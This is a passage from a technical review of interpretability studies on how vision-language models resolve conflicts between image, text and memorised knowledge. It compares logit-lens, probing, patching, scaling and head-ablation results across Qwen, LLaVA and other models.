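The latent decision alignment rate (LDAR) is the share of items on which the target scores higher than the competitor. It stays near chance (50%) in the shallow layers and rises to over 95% in the deep ones.

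The model obeyed the instruction on these items, so the target's answer is also the answer the model gave. The 95% could therefore mean that the scores reflect the choice the model is about to make, or only that they reflect which source the instruction named, with no bearing on the output. Cases where the model disobeyed the instruction can distinguish these explanations, because its answer then differs from the named source's.

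Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the choice they could read at the instruction tokens with the choice at the generated token. In layers 20–25, the two matched on over 90% of items, whether or not the model followed the instruction. This supports the first reading, but agreement alone doesn't show that one position passes the choice to the other, since both could get it from the image and the text context.

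In the same layers, blocking the generated token from attending to the instruction tokens caused the modality following ratio to collapse, while blocking it from attending to the context that held the target's answer had almost no effect. By this depth, then, the generated token no longer needs to attend directly to the photograph or the passage.

The first version divides the whole input into image, text context and instruction, with no separate group for the question. If the question counts as part of the instruction, the cut also hides "How many people are there?" from the generated token. Some of the collapse could then occur because the model no longer has access to the question, which MFR would count as a failure to follow the instruction. A better control would cut only the tokens that name the source.

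### Attention or MLP

Zhang and colleagues also split each layer's effect on the answer margin into an attention part and an MLP part. With $\Delta S = \Phi_{\text{target}} - \Phi_{\text{competitor}}$ as the margin, the attention block's contribution is

$$\delta_A^l = \Delta S(H^{l-1} + A^l) - \Delta S(H^{l-1})$$

and the MLP's contribution is

$$\delta_F^l = \Delta S(H^l) - \Delta S(H^{l-1} + A^l)$$

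The two add up to the layer's total effect on the margin. The same calculation works for the target's score alone.

In an invented example, the instruction names the image, and the scores entering a layer are 10 for "two" and 9 for "three". Adding the attention output changes the scores to 13 and 10, and adding the MLP output changes them to 15 and 13. The margin of "two" over "three" goes from 1 to 3 to 2, so attention contributes +2 and the MLP −1. The MLP's contribution is negative even though it raises the score for "two", because it raises the score for "three" by more.

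Attention in the shallow layers raised the scores of both answers about equally, so the margin between them barely changed. Most of the growth in the margin came from attention in the deep layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that shallow attention delivers information from both sources and deep attention selects between them.

The first version also reported that deep MLPs often reduced the margin, as in the invented example, and called them an "adversarial force" that attention has to overcome. The revision found no consistent MLP behaviour. Later work that cites the paper as evidence that MLPs resist the instruction relies on a claim the revision dropped.

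The MLPs may still contribute to the choice even though their measured contribution is inconsistent. The MLP in each layer works on vectors that already include the attention output, so it may be passing on or transforming what attention delivered. The maximum in $\Phi$ can also switch to a different token or word between the two steps. The calculation only tracks how scores change during a normal run, without editing anything.

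*Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* replaces MLP outputs in the layers where the model settles on an answer. This changed 73.3% of text-following answers in Qwen2.5-VL and 23.4% in LLaVA-v1.6, a difference the paper attributes to the mechanism being concentrated in one architecture and distributed in the other. It concludes that the MLP is necessary but not sufficient for following text, because it favours the language side only when conflicting text in the prompt activates it.

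These results are compatible with the revision of *Instruction Anchor*, because an MLP that matters only on certain items could easily show no consistent pattern on average. Deep attention is the best-supported place to look, but in Qwen2.5-VL an edit to the MLPs can reverse most text-following answers, so a search limited to heads would give an incomplete account of the choice.

### Layers of commitment

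The same study used the logit lens to find where each model's answer settles. In LLaVA-v1.6 this happens in the middle layers, while in Qwen2.5-VL the leading answer changes abruptly in the late layers. Layer numbers from one model are therefore a poor guide to another, even when both receive the same conflicts.

*Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Michaels and colleagues, 2025) separates detecting a conflict from resolving it. The researchers used LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 5,600 coloured shapes with captions that name the wrong colour. At each layer, they trained a probe on the last token's vector to tell conflicts from other items. To guard against a probe that succeeds by memorising colours or counting colour words, they tested it on colours it had not seen in training and included harmless captions that mention another colour for a different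 shape.

The probes were highly accurate from layer 10 onwards. Nguyen and colleagues then measured how much attention the final token pays to the caption's colour word. They compared conflicts with non-conflicts and, separately, conflicts where the model answered from the image with those where it answered from the text. The first difference peaked in earlier layers than the second, although both appeared mainly after layer 15, and the two came mostly from different heads.

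This suggests that the model detects the conflict before resolving it, but the researchers acknowledge that the attention evidence is correlational. They did not measure whether an edit affects detection or resolution. The probe's signal was strongest when the model was most undecided between the two answers, and a strong signal did little to predict which source the model would follow. So a head that helps detect conflicts could look important in a comparison of conflicting and ordinary prompts without influencing the choice.

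For conflicts between image and memory, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues apply the logit lens to the last token and record the first layer at which the image's answer has a stable lead over the memorised one.

| Study | Model | What the researchers observed | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Choice readable at instruction tokens agrees with the generated token | Layers 20–25 of 28 |
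| *Mechanistic Analysis* | LLaVA-v1.6 | Model commits to an answer | Middle of the network |
| *Mechanistic Analysis* | Qwen2.5-VL | Leading answer flips | Late layers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Probe detects a conflict | From layer 10 of 28 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Attention differs with the source followed | Mainly after layer 15 |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT | Image's colour overtakes the memorised one | Layer 12.7 of 32 on average |
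| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision | Image's colour overtakes the memorised one | Layer 16.8 of 28 on average |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | Image's colour overtakes the memorised one | Layer 19.8 of 28 on average |

LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-v1.6, reaches its crossover 40% of the way through the network, compared with 71% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Results from two studies with different kinds of conflict therefore roughly match, with the choice made earlier in LLaVA than in Qwen. The match is only rough because one study used Qwen2-VL and the other Qwen2.5-VL.

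The depth also depends on the question and the size of the model. Qwen2-VL-7B's crossover came at 71% for questions about colour and 64% for questions about size. In the 72B version, the crossover for colour came at 57%. LLaVA-v1.5's crossover came later in the larger model, at 52% in the 13B version compared with 42% in the 7B version, although Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe earlier crossovers as a general effect of scale. An early crossover doesn't make a model more reliable. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B cross at similar depths, 60% and 66%, but the final layer favours the image's colour on 96% of items in LLaVA-OneVision and 58% in InternVL2-8B.

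Timing may nevertheless explain some failures. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied prompts that contradict what a model has memorised about an entity. Models tended to follow the prompt when the entity appeared as text, but to answer from memory when it appeared as an image. The researchers attribute this to the extra layers a model needs to identify what an image shows, which leave too few layers to suppress the memorised fact.

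### What the logit lens can miss in early layers

A model can encode the image's answer well before a crossover at 71% of depth. In the ten models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested, probes could identify the colour with an AUC above 0.86 at 10% of depth and above 0.99 by the middle of the network. The logit lens shows the image's colour taking the lead much later, at 36–71% of depth. Unlike the lens, a probe can learn whatever direction encodes the colour at a given layer.

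This weakens one part of the argument in *Instruction Anchor*. The claim that shallow layers transfer information without selecting is based on lens readings near 50%, but the lens would give the same readings if a selection existed in a form it couldn't decode. Adding Chinese answer forms helps when an intermediate vector decodes into a Chinese word, but not when it doesn't yet resemble any word. The finding about routes into the instruction tokens is better supported, because the knockouts don't depend on the lens at intermediate layers.

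Probes for the picture's label can't show where the choice begins, because they detect whether the label is present, not whether the model has chosen it. A more direct test would train a probe on the instruction tokens at each layer to predict which source the model will eventually answer from. The test should use prompts with both instructions and include many cases where the model fails to follow them. Otherwise, the probe could succeed just by detecting which source the instruction names. If the probe did well in the shallow layers, the choice would begin earlier than the lens results suggest.

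The best layer for changing the answer may also be earlier than the layer where the choice becomes visible. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues added a vector to InternVL2-8B's residual stream that pushes the answer towards the colour in the picture. Adding it at layer 3 raised accuracy from 83.6% to 87.0%, while adding it at layer 19 had no effect and at layer 26 gained 0.3 percentage points. The improvement at layer 3 is only ten more correct answers out of 293, but it fits their view that the crossover marks where a decision is observed and not where to change it. A search limited to layers where the margin is already growing could therefore miss early heads that affect the choice only through later layers.

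## Ranking individual heads

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 attention heads, and limiting a search to its deeper layers still leaves several hundred. To find the few that matter, researchers score and rank the heads. Studies of modality conflict have used four scoring procedures, which differ in what they do to a head, at which token, and what they compare the result with. As a result, a head near the top of one ranking can score zero under another procedure.

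### Reading a head's contribution to the margin

The cheapest procedure doesn't change the model at all. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang and colleagues had already split each layer's effect on the answer margin into an attention part and an MLP part, and they split the attention part further into single heads. They take the vectors at the instruction tokens as they enter layer $l$, add the output of head $j$ alone, and apply the logit lens before and after:

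$$\delta^{l,j} = \Delta S(H^{l-1} + \text{Head}^{l,j}) - \Delta S(H^{l-1})$$

As before, $\Delta S$ is the target answer's highest score at any instruction token minus the competing answer's highest score. Suppose the instruction names the image, so the target answer is "two" and the competing answer is "three". As the vectors enter the layer, "two" scores 10.0 and "three" scores 9.0. Adding one head's output changes these scores to 10.8 and 9.1. $\Delta S$ rises from 1.0 to 1.7, so the head's score is 0.7.

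Scoring all the heads takes one model run per item, because a program can save every head's output during that run and compute the scores afterwards. Zhang and colleagues average the scores over items on which the model obeyed the instruction, and make separate lists for text and image instructions. In both lists, only a few heads in deep layers change the margin strongly.

The two lists of top 40 heads have five heads in common, and all five rank in the top ten. The researchers call these five modality-shared and describe most of the others as specialised for a single modality. Two random lists of 40 heads out of 784 would share about two, so an overlap of five would not be remarkable on its own. But if the five are in the top ten of both lists, chance is a poor explanation, since two random lists of ten would share 0.13 heads on average.

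The lists alone don't justify calling a head "specialised". A head that appears only in the image list could have a score near zero under text instructions, or a large negative score because it pushes towards the image when the user has asked for the text. A researcher can tell these cases apart only by checking each head's score on the other task.

Attribution gives a head credit only for what it writes directly in the direction of an answer. For example, a head in layer 5 might mark the instruction tokens as "image requested", and a head in layer 18 might use this mark to fetch "two" from the photograph. The layer 18 head would get all the credit, even though it would have fetched nothing without the layer 5 head. The ranking also depends on how well the lens decodes each layer and on how the procedure combines scores for synonyms. When Zhang and colleagues manipulated the heads they had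 found by averaging, the modality following ratio shifted by only about 20 percentage points, compared with around 60 for the heads they had found using the highest score.

### Swapping in outputs from a single source

A more direct approach is to change a head's output and see how that affects the answer. *Beyond Modality Preference* does this by activation patching, using three versions of each item: the image with a conflicting text context, the image without the text context, and the text context without the image. It records each head's output at the last prompt token in the two single-source runs, then repeats the conflict run with one head's output replaced by its output from one of those runs.

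With $\Delta$ as the image answer's log-probability minus the text answer's, the two effects of a head are

$$C_V = \Delta(\text{conflict, with image-only output}) - \Delta(\text{conflict})$$

$$C_T = \Delta(\text{conflict}) - \Delta(\text{conflict, with text-only output})$$

Both are positive if the image-only output moves the answer towards the image and the text-only output moves it towards the text. The head's score is the smaller of the two, with negative effects set to zero, averaged over items:

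$$C = \text{average over items of } \min\big(\max(C_V, 0),\ \max(C_T, 0)\big)$$

A head with effects of 1.2 and 0.4 scores 0.4. A head with effects of 3.0 and −0.2 scores 0, even though its image-only output moves the answer further than either of the first head's outputs. The rule suits the paper's aim of finding heads that can push the answer both ways, but it would exclude the second head, which is a strong candidate for someone who only wants the model to trust the image.

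Because the score takes the minimum on each item before averaging, a head scores above zero only if it has both effects on the same item. A head with effects of 2.0 and 0 on half of the items, and 0 and 2.0 on the other half, scores 0 even though each effect averages 1.0. Noise can raise a score because the rule counts negative values as zero. A head with effects of 0.3 and 0.2 on one item and −0.3 and −0.2 on another scores 0.1, even though both effects average zero. This matters most in small samples, and the paper uses only ten items to select its top 30 heads, which it calls arbitration heads.

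The paper defends the small sample with heat maps for Qwen3-VL-8B, in which the strongest heads stay in similar places as the number of items grows. It doesn't report how many of the 30 heads stay the same. A comparison with other sets of heads is stronger evidence that the ranking works. Steering towards the image with 30 random heads left the share of image answers on MC² at 47.50%, almost the same as without steering. Random heads from the same layers as the selected ones raised it to 54.75%, and the selected heads raised it to 79.50%. So most of the gain depends on choosing the right heads within a layer.

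A high score still doesn't show that a head chooses between sources. A late head might only write out the answer that earlier layers determined, such as "two" in the image-only run and "three" in the text-only run. Patching in either output moves the answer in the matching direction, so the head scores well in both directions even though earlier layers determined the answer. The ranking prompts also don't name a source, so they can't show whether a head responds to an instruction to follow one.

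### Replacing a false premise with a neutral question

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied questions with a false premise. They used MMMC, a benchmark that Zongmeng Zhang and colleagues built for such conflicts, which pairs each misleading question with a neutral one about the same image. To get two rival words, they ranked heads on conflicts about objects, where the hallucinated answer $y_h$ fits the premise, the factual answer $y_f$ fits the picture, and each is a single token. Their margin is

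$$L(x) = \log p(y_h \mid x) - \log p(y_f \mid x)$$

They run the model on both questions, then repeat the misleading run with one head's output taken from the neutral run. The head's score is the average drop in the margin over 256 items:

$$I^{l,j} = \text{average over items of } \big[L(\text{misleading}) - L(\text{misleading, with neutral output})\big]$$

If the margin is 1.5 in the misleading run and falls to 0.9 after the swap, the head's original output contributed 0.6 to the error, and Jiang and colleagues call it a hallucination-driving head. If the margin rises to 1.8, the head scores −0.3 and counts as a hallucination-resisting head.

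Jiang and colleagues call this path patching, but their formula replaces a head's whole output and lets every later component change in response. In Jin and colleagues' work on text-only models, path patching also froze the other heads, which separates a head's own effect from the effects of heads that react to it. By that standard, Jiang and colleagues use ordinary activation patching, and their scores include indirect effects. They take the outputs from the pass in which the model reads the prompt but don't specify the token position, which anyone repeating the work would need to settle first.

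The ranking covered heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL3-8B. In all five models, driving and resisting heads were concentrated in the middle and deep layers, and the total driving score was higher than the total resisting score, by a factor of 1.51 on average. The resisting effect was concentrated in fewer heads. On average, the top five resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of the total resisting score, while the top five driving heads accounted for 14.0% of the total driving score. In a model with these average values, the top five resisting heads would have a combined score about 1.3 times that of the top five driving heads.

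Jiang and colleagues conclude that many modest driving heads outweigh a few strong resisting ones. But the larger driving total may be largely a result of the set-up. To mislead the model, the false premise should raise the wrong answer's advantage above its level with the neutral question. If that increase passes mainly through attention heads and their effects roughly add up, the heads' scores must sum to a positive number, so the driving heads must outweigh the resisting ones. The finding that resistance is concentrated in fewer heads doesn't follow from the set-up, so it is more informative.

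The ranking is fairly stable. When the researchers split the items in half and ranked the heads on each half, the two top-30 lists overlapped on average by 79.6% for driving heads and 64.7% for resisting heads. The overlap may be lower for resisting heads because only a few of them are strong. The rest of their top 30 would then have small scores and be easily reordered.

A head that supports the picture equally in both runs gets a score of zero, because swapping its output changes nothing. The resisting heads are therefore the ones that support the factual answer more when the premise is false. Jiang and colleagues say that the labels describe a head's effect during a conflict, not the kind of signal it processes.

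### Scaling one head at a time

Hua and colleagues multiply one head's output at the last prompt token by a factor $\alpha$ and count the model's answers at each of 21 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from −10 to 10. They don't use a comparison input. They test 200 prompts, two for each of 100 conflicting image-caption pairs from Pascal VOC, with one asking about the image and the other about the caption.

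Let $f_{\text{image}}(\alpha)$ be the share of correct answers when the prompt asks about the image, and $f_{\text{caption}}(\alpha)$ the share when it asks about the caption. The way these change as $\alpha$ increases determines a head's class:

| Class | $f_{\text{image}}$ | $f_{\text{caption}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Router head | Rises | Rises |
| Image promotion head | Rises | Falls |
| Caption promotion head | Falls | Rises |

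A router head favours whichever source is requested in the prompt, while a promotion head favours the same source regardless of the prompt. Head 26 in layer 19 (L19H26) is an image promotion head. Multiplying its output by ten on Pascal VOC raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on questions about the image and lowered it by 31.0 points on questions about the caption.

A head qualifies only if its curves rise or fall steadily, with small exceptions allowed, and a drop in answers from one source comes with a rise in answers from the other. The second condition excludes heads whose scaling just makes the model produce nonsense, which the margins in the patching studies can't detect. The curves were noisy and often changed direction, and a head with a weak pattern could fit more than one class, so Hua and colleagues report only the clearest cases.

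They rank the heads within a class in two ways. For either type of question, the measures are roughly

$$\Delta_1 = \max_{\alpha} f(\alpha) - f(1) \qquad\qquad \Delta_2 = \max_{\alpha} f(\alpha) - \min_{\alpha} f(\alpha)$$

$\Delta_1$, which Hua and colleagues call intervenability, is the largest improvement over the normal model. $\Delta_2$ measures how strongly a head shows the pattern of its class over the whole range. The two measures can rank heads differently. L12H7 shows the pattern of an image promotion head very clearly, but L19H26 produces a larger improvement. Hua and colleagues used $\Delta_1$ to choose heads for their later experiments.

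Choosing heads by their improvement on Pascal VOC is risky because the model already answers about 92 of the 100 image prompts correctly, so changing a head can correct at most about eight more. An accuracy of 92% on 100 prompts also has a standard error of nearly three points. With 784 heads and 20 factors to choose from, some heads will look good by luck, so Hua and colleagues needed their further tests on other datasets to confirm the selected heads.

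Editing only the last token also limits which heads they could find. In Zhang and colleagues' account, the model largely selects a source at the instruction tokens, and later tokens collect the result. A head that affects this selection at the instruction tokens would keep its normal output there in this experiment, so scaling it at the last token might have no effect. *Beyond Modality Preference* has the same limitation. Attribution at the instruction tokens, in turn, can't find heads that carry the result from there to the answer.

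### One head under four procedures

Each name from these studies refers to a different test, though the names sound interchangeable. A hypothetical head might always add 2 to the margin in favour of the photograph's answer, whatever the prompt asks.

Attribution gives this head a score of +2 under an image instruction and −2 under a text instruction. It appears only in the image list, so it counts as modality-specific. Scaling identifies it as an image promotion head. Comparing misleading and neutral questions gives it a score of zero because it behaves the same way in both runs.

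A head that only ever supports the image can count as an arbitration head, even though the rule seems to require effects in both directions. Suppose a head adds 2 to the photograph's answer in the conflict run. Removing the image takes away this support, so $C_T$ is 2. If the head's output is the same in the image-only run as in the conflict run, $C_V$ is 0 and so is the score. But if the head is slightly stronger without a competing text and adds 2.5 in the image-only run, $C_V$ is 0.5 and so is the score.

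A head that adds 2 for whichever source the instruction names scores +2 in both attribution lists, which makes it a shared head, and scaling identifies it as a router head. Of the classes, "shared" and "router" match most closely. The other two studies rank heads on prompts that don't name a source, so their scores are of little use for identifying such a head.

### Costs and strength of evidence

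The number of model runs varies widely. The table gives the counts for a model with 784 heads, using each study's number of items and assuming one run is enough to measure a margin or an answer.

| Procedure | Token position | Runs per item | Items | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (Zhang and colleagues) | Instruction tokens | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Single-source patching (*Beyond Modality Preference*) | Last prompt token | 1,571 | 10 | 15,710 |
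| Neutral-question patching (Jiang and colleagues) | Not specified | 786 | 256 | 201,216 |
| Scaling (Hua and colleagues) | Last prompt token | 15,681 | 200 | 3,136,200 |

Single-source patching needs three unedited runs per item and two edited runs for each head. Neutral-question patching needs two unedited runs and one edited run for each head. Scaling needs one unedited run, which also covers the factor of 1, and 20 edited runs for each head.

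Hua and colleagues report that finding the important heads took between half a day and a day and a half per model, despite the three million runs. An edit at the last token leaves all earlier positions unchanged, so a program can store their keys and values once and recompute only the last position for each edit. This takes far less compute than processing the whole prompt again. Storing keys and values saves less for edits at the instruction tokens, because the program must recompute everything after them.

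Attribution takes little compute, but it provides weaker evidence than patching or scaling. It never changes the model, so a high score only suggests that a head is worth testing. Patching and scaling change a head's output, so they show directly whether doing so changes the answer. After ranking the heads, Zhang and colleagues get this direct evidence by switching the top ones off and turning them up.

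An intervention only supports claims about the specific edit tested. *Beyond Modality Preference* ranks heads by replacing their outputs at the last token, but it steers the model by shifting their attention scores at every token. Its ranking therefore only suggests which heads to steer, and the evidence that steering them works has to come from the steering results.

Besides needing less compute, attribution avoids a problem with editing heads. If a later head compensates for the edit, the answer hardly changes and the edited head gets a low score, however much it normally contributes. Attribution doesn't change the network, so it scores both heads on what they write. A head that ranks high by attribution and low by patching may have a backup, and editing the two together could test this.

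### How the comparison input changes the ranking

Every patching score measures the difference between two runs, so the second input matters as much as the first. If the first input is the bench photograph of two people with a caption that says there are three, an experimenter could create the second by removing the photograph, adding random noise to its vectors, or editing it to show three people.

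Suppose a photograph shows two people, and one head encodes that number and adds 2 to the margin of "two" over "three". Removing the photograph eliminates this contribution, so the head's measured effect is 2. If the experimenter instead edits the photograph to show three people, the head subtracts 2 from the margin, and its measured effect is 4. Another head may respond only to whether the prompt contains an image. Removing the photograph changes its output, but editing the number of people doesn't. This head could therefore rank high in the first experiment, despite having nothing to do with the count, and last in the second.

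Removing the image or the text still leaves the model with a normal input, since models often answer questions about one without the other. But removal can cut more than a thousand tokens, which shifts the positions of later tokens and spreads attention over fewer tokens overall. Some of the measured effect may come from those changes.

Noise keeps the prompt the same length but produces vectors that no real photograph would. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had shown that noise can give illusory patching results in text models, so Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, instead used pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. For text, they replaced the two answer options in the question with others of the same token length.

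Golovanevsky and colleagues compared using image pairs with using noise in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in BLIP, an older model in which text tokens read the image through separate cross-attention layers. When they patched the MLPs, early and middle layers were important with image pairs, but only the last layer stood out with noise. The comparison covers whole attention blocks and MLPs, so it doesn't show how much noise would change the ranking of individual heads. They prefer image pairs partly because the results agree with those from changed text and with earlier findings about middle layers. That is reasonable, but nobody knows the true importance of each layer, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the choice of input changes the result than that either result is correct.

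Their results for single heads, which don't involve noise, show that it also matters whether the experimenter changes the image or the text. They looked for heads with effects at least two standard deviations above average across three tasks. In LLaVA, 12 heads met this standard only when the image changed, two only when the text changed, and seven in both cases. A study that changed only the text would have missed 12 of the 21 heads.

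A head can have a large effect on every task without dealing with the content of the image. Golovanevsky and colleagues found that the seven heads that mattered for both sources mainly reduce attention to a few uninformative image patches that otherwise receive very high weights. Such a head could easily appear in a ranking for modality conflict because it affects how well the model reads any picture.

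Image pairs are harder to make than noise, but they don't have to come from an existing dataset. Golovanevsky and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to change one element of a picture, such as moving a seated man from sand to a chair. The patching results for whole blocks were very similar to those from dataset pairs. The researchers warn that generated images can contain other changes, such as extra fingers, so someone should check the pairs.

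A better comparison for finding heads that respond to the instruction would keep the image and caption fixed and change only which one the prompt names. The experimenter would run the bench prompt once with "according to the image" and once with "according to the caption", then patch one head at a time from the second run into the first. Heads that only carry content should have little effect. Late heads that write out the chosen answer would still score high, because the answer differs between the runs. Freezing the other heads, as Jin and colleagues did, or patching at the instruction tokens would help separate these late heads from heads that act earlier. None of the four rankings uses this comparison, although Hua and colleagues already have suitable prompts.

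### Which procedure to use

Attribution is the obvious first method to use on a new model because it scores every head with one run per item. The researcher should apply it under both instructions and record negative scores as well as the top of each list. The researcher should then test the heads it identifies by intervening on them, using items that were not used in the ranking.

Scaling is the best of the four methods for distinguishing router heads from promotion heads, and it doesn't have to be run on every head. Testing a shortlist of 40 heads with the same factors and prompts would take about 160,000 runs instead of three million. The shortlist should include some heads from earlier layers, because attribution tends to miss heads that act only through later ones. It's also better to use a dataset on which the model often fails to follow the instruction, since Pascal VOC leaves little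 room for improvement.

The single-source patching score suits controlling a model rather than explaining it. It favours heads that can push the answer in both directions, and it doesn't matter for control whether a head determines the choice or only passes it on.

To learn why a model accepts false premises, a researcher should compare each misleading question with a neutral one, as Jiang and colleagues do. The heads this comparison identifies may have little to do with instructions about sources, so they aren't a substitute for router heads. Evidence that a head carries out the user's choice of source has to come from an edit that includes the instruction tokens.

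## Switching heads off to test whether they are needed

To test whether a model needs the top-ranked heads, researchers switch them off and count how often it still answers from the source named in the instruction. A large drop shows that the model was using those heads, whether to select the source, carry the answer's content or keep the reply in a usable form.

### Blocking 40 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B

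Zhang and colleagues start with items on which the model follows the instruction, so its MFR on them is 100%. They take the heads with the highest attribution scores and set their outputs to zero at every instruction token. The heads still work at all other positions, so they can still copy information from the photograph straight to the position where the model writes its answer.

Blocking the top 40 heads lowered the MFR by nearly 60 percentage points when the instruction named the text. Blocking 40 random heads had a negligible effect, so the drop depended on which heads were blocked.

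Random heads from the whole network are a fairly weak control because the top-ranked heads are mostly in deep layers, which might be sensitive to any edit. A stricter control would draw random heads from the same layers, as *Beyond Modality Preference* did in its steering tests. It would also use heads whose outputs are similar in size to those of the top-ranked heads, because zeroing a larger output disturbs the residual stream more.

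The researchers also blocked only the five heads that their text and image lists share, which had almost no effect. A fair comparison would be with five specialised heads, not a group of 40. Still, it is surprising that the model can lose half of its ten highest-scoring heads and follow the instruction almost every time. Zhang and colleagues take the need to block many heads as a sign that the choice depends on a group of heads rather than a single master head.

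The 40 heads probably do more than apply the instruction. If blocking them only removed the instruction's influence, the model should return to its usual preference. The items come from MC², where *Beyond Modality Preference* found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives the text's answer 55.25% of the time when the prompt names no source. That rate should be even higher on Zhang and colleagues' items, since they kept only those on which the model had followed the text. With the heads blocked, however, the model followed the text on only a little over 40% of them. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but it suggests that some of the blocked heads carry the text's content or push the model towards the text whatever the instruction is.

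Reporting how many of the failures give the image's answer and how many give neither would help to settle this. Another simple addition would be to block the heads on the text list while the instruction names the image, to see whether they act as router heads or promote the text.

### Checking for general damage

Blocking heads could also make a model worse at everything. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran three general benchmarks with 30 heads blocked.

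| Benchmark | What it tests | Normal model | 30 heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 63.10 | 63.32 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 68.3 | 66.9 |
| IFEval | Obeying instructions about a reply's form | 66.4 | 65.3 |

The largest benchmark loss is 1.4 points, which is small compared with the 60-point drop in MFR. However, the MFR drop comes from switching off 40 heads, while the benchmark tests switch off at most 30. The ten extra heads rank lower, so switching them off may do little further damage, but this wasn't tested. A study should run its capability checks with exactly the same heads switched off as in its main result.

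MMLU and IFEval contain no images, and TextVQA has no competing caption. These benchmarks also don't test whether the model can still answer the MC² questions when it has only one source. If the blocked model got 85% of these questions right from the text alone, the heads would matter mainly when the sources conflict, as expected of heads that select a source. If it got only 40% right, the block would have removed the text's content, and the drop in MFR would be little evidence of selection.

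### Removing heads that drive or resist an error

Jiang and colleagues tested models on 500 questions that they had not used to rank the heads, zeroing either the driving heads, which push a model towards a false premise, or the resisting heads, which push it away. They did not select these questions by how the models answered, so the hallucination rate, the share of answers that follow the false premise, could rise or fall.

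In all five models, removing driving heads lowered the rate and removing resisting heads raised it. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads as driving heads left the rate close to normal, averaged over five draws. The opposite effects are stronger evidence than a drop alone, because general damage would be unlikely to lower the rate for one set of heads and raise it for the other.

The next table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false premise before and after the researchers removed the driving heads, which they had found using only false premises about objects. The last column comes from a separate benchmark, SCI-SemanticConflict, in which the text replaces an object in the picture with another.

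| Model | Heads removed | Objects | Attributes | Relations | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28.8 → 22.5 | 55.4 → 48.4 | 56.9 → 47.4 | 64.0 → 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30 | 30.5 → 25.9 | 55.7 → 44.3 | 58.8 → 55.5 | 44.6 → 39.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 47 | 69.0 → 42.9 | 84.9 → 59.1 | 80.3 → 62.3 | 94.0 → 75.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 50 | 44.4 → 22.4 | 65.4 → 33.0 | 67.7 → 47.7 | 94.8 → 76.1 |
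| LLaVA-7B | 64 | 86.4 → 66.1 | 94.3 → 77.4 | 92.5 → 79.5 | 99.2 → 95.0 |

The rate fell in every case, so the heads aren't specific to objects. But most of the errors remained. Removing 30 driving heads from Qwen2.5-VL-7B left about four in five of its object hallucinations. Models with more heads removed mostly improved more, so we can't tell from the table whether driving heads matter more in LLaVA-NeXT than in Qwen or whether the researchers just removed more of them.

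Jiang and colleagues also removed both groups together. The rate was between the results of removing each group alone, and often close to or above its normal level. They conclude that a few resisting heads have a large effect on behaviour, even though their total score in the ranking was smaller. The comparison is uneven in all but the two Qwen models, because the joint test removed 30 heads of each kind while the test of driving heads alone removed up to 64. In LLaVA-7B, for example, the joint test left in place more than half of the 64 driving heads, which would raise the rate even if the resisting heads had no effect.

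Removing heads can also lower the hallucination rate by damaging the model, since a garbled answer doesn't follow the false premise. Jiang and colleagues found that the more driving heads they removed, the less accurately the models answered neutral questions. They therefore apply the edit as a remedy only when they detect a conflict.

### Heads behind memorised answers

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied whether models answer from an image or from their own knowledge. They showed models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour strawberries usually are. Only the question changes between the two runs, so any difference in a head's output is a response to the question. They then replaced each head's output at the last token in one run with its output from the other. Heads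 that moved the answer strongly towards the run the new output came from count as promoting heads, and heads that moved it the other way count as suppressing heads.

The researchers then zeroed all the promoting heads at the last token, using only items on which the model had answered the first question with the image's colour and the second with the usual colour.

| Model | Items | Heads zeroed | Memorised answers changed | Image answers changed |
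|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80 | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly answered "blue" even when asked what colour strawberries usually are. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to override the image with memorised knowledge. They found the same pattern on a second dataset with more varied unusual objects, such as a cube-shaped watermelon. Removing the heads there changed 38–59% of memorised answers and 4–14% of image answers, but each model was tested on only 17 to 33 items.

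The reported share of necessary heads, 2.5–4.8% of the total, is misleading for two reasons. First, it includes the suppressing heads, and zeroing those changed only 0.5–19.2% of memorised answers. The promoting heads alone make up 1.6–3.8%. Second, the share depends heavily on the cut-off, which counts a head only if its score is more than two standard deviations from the average. In a normal distribution, 4.6% of values lie that far out, so this rule would select a similar share of heads even if the model had no special group. The ablation is much better evidence that a few heads matter.

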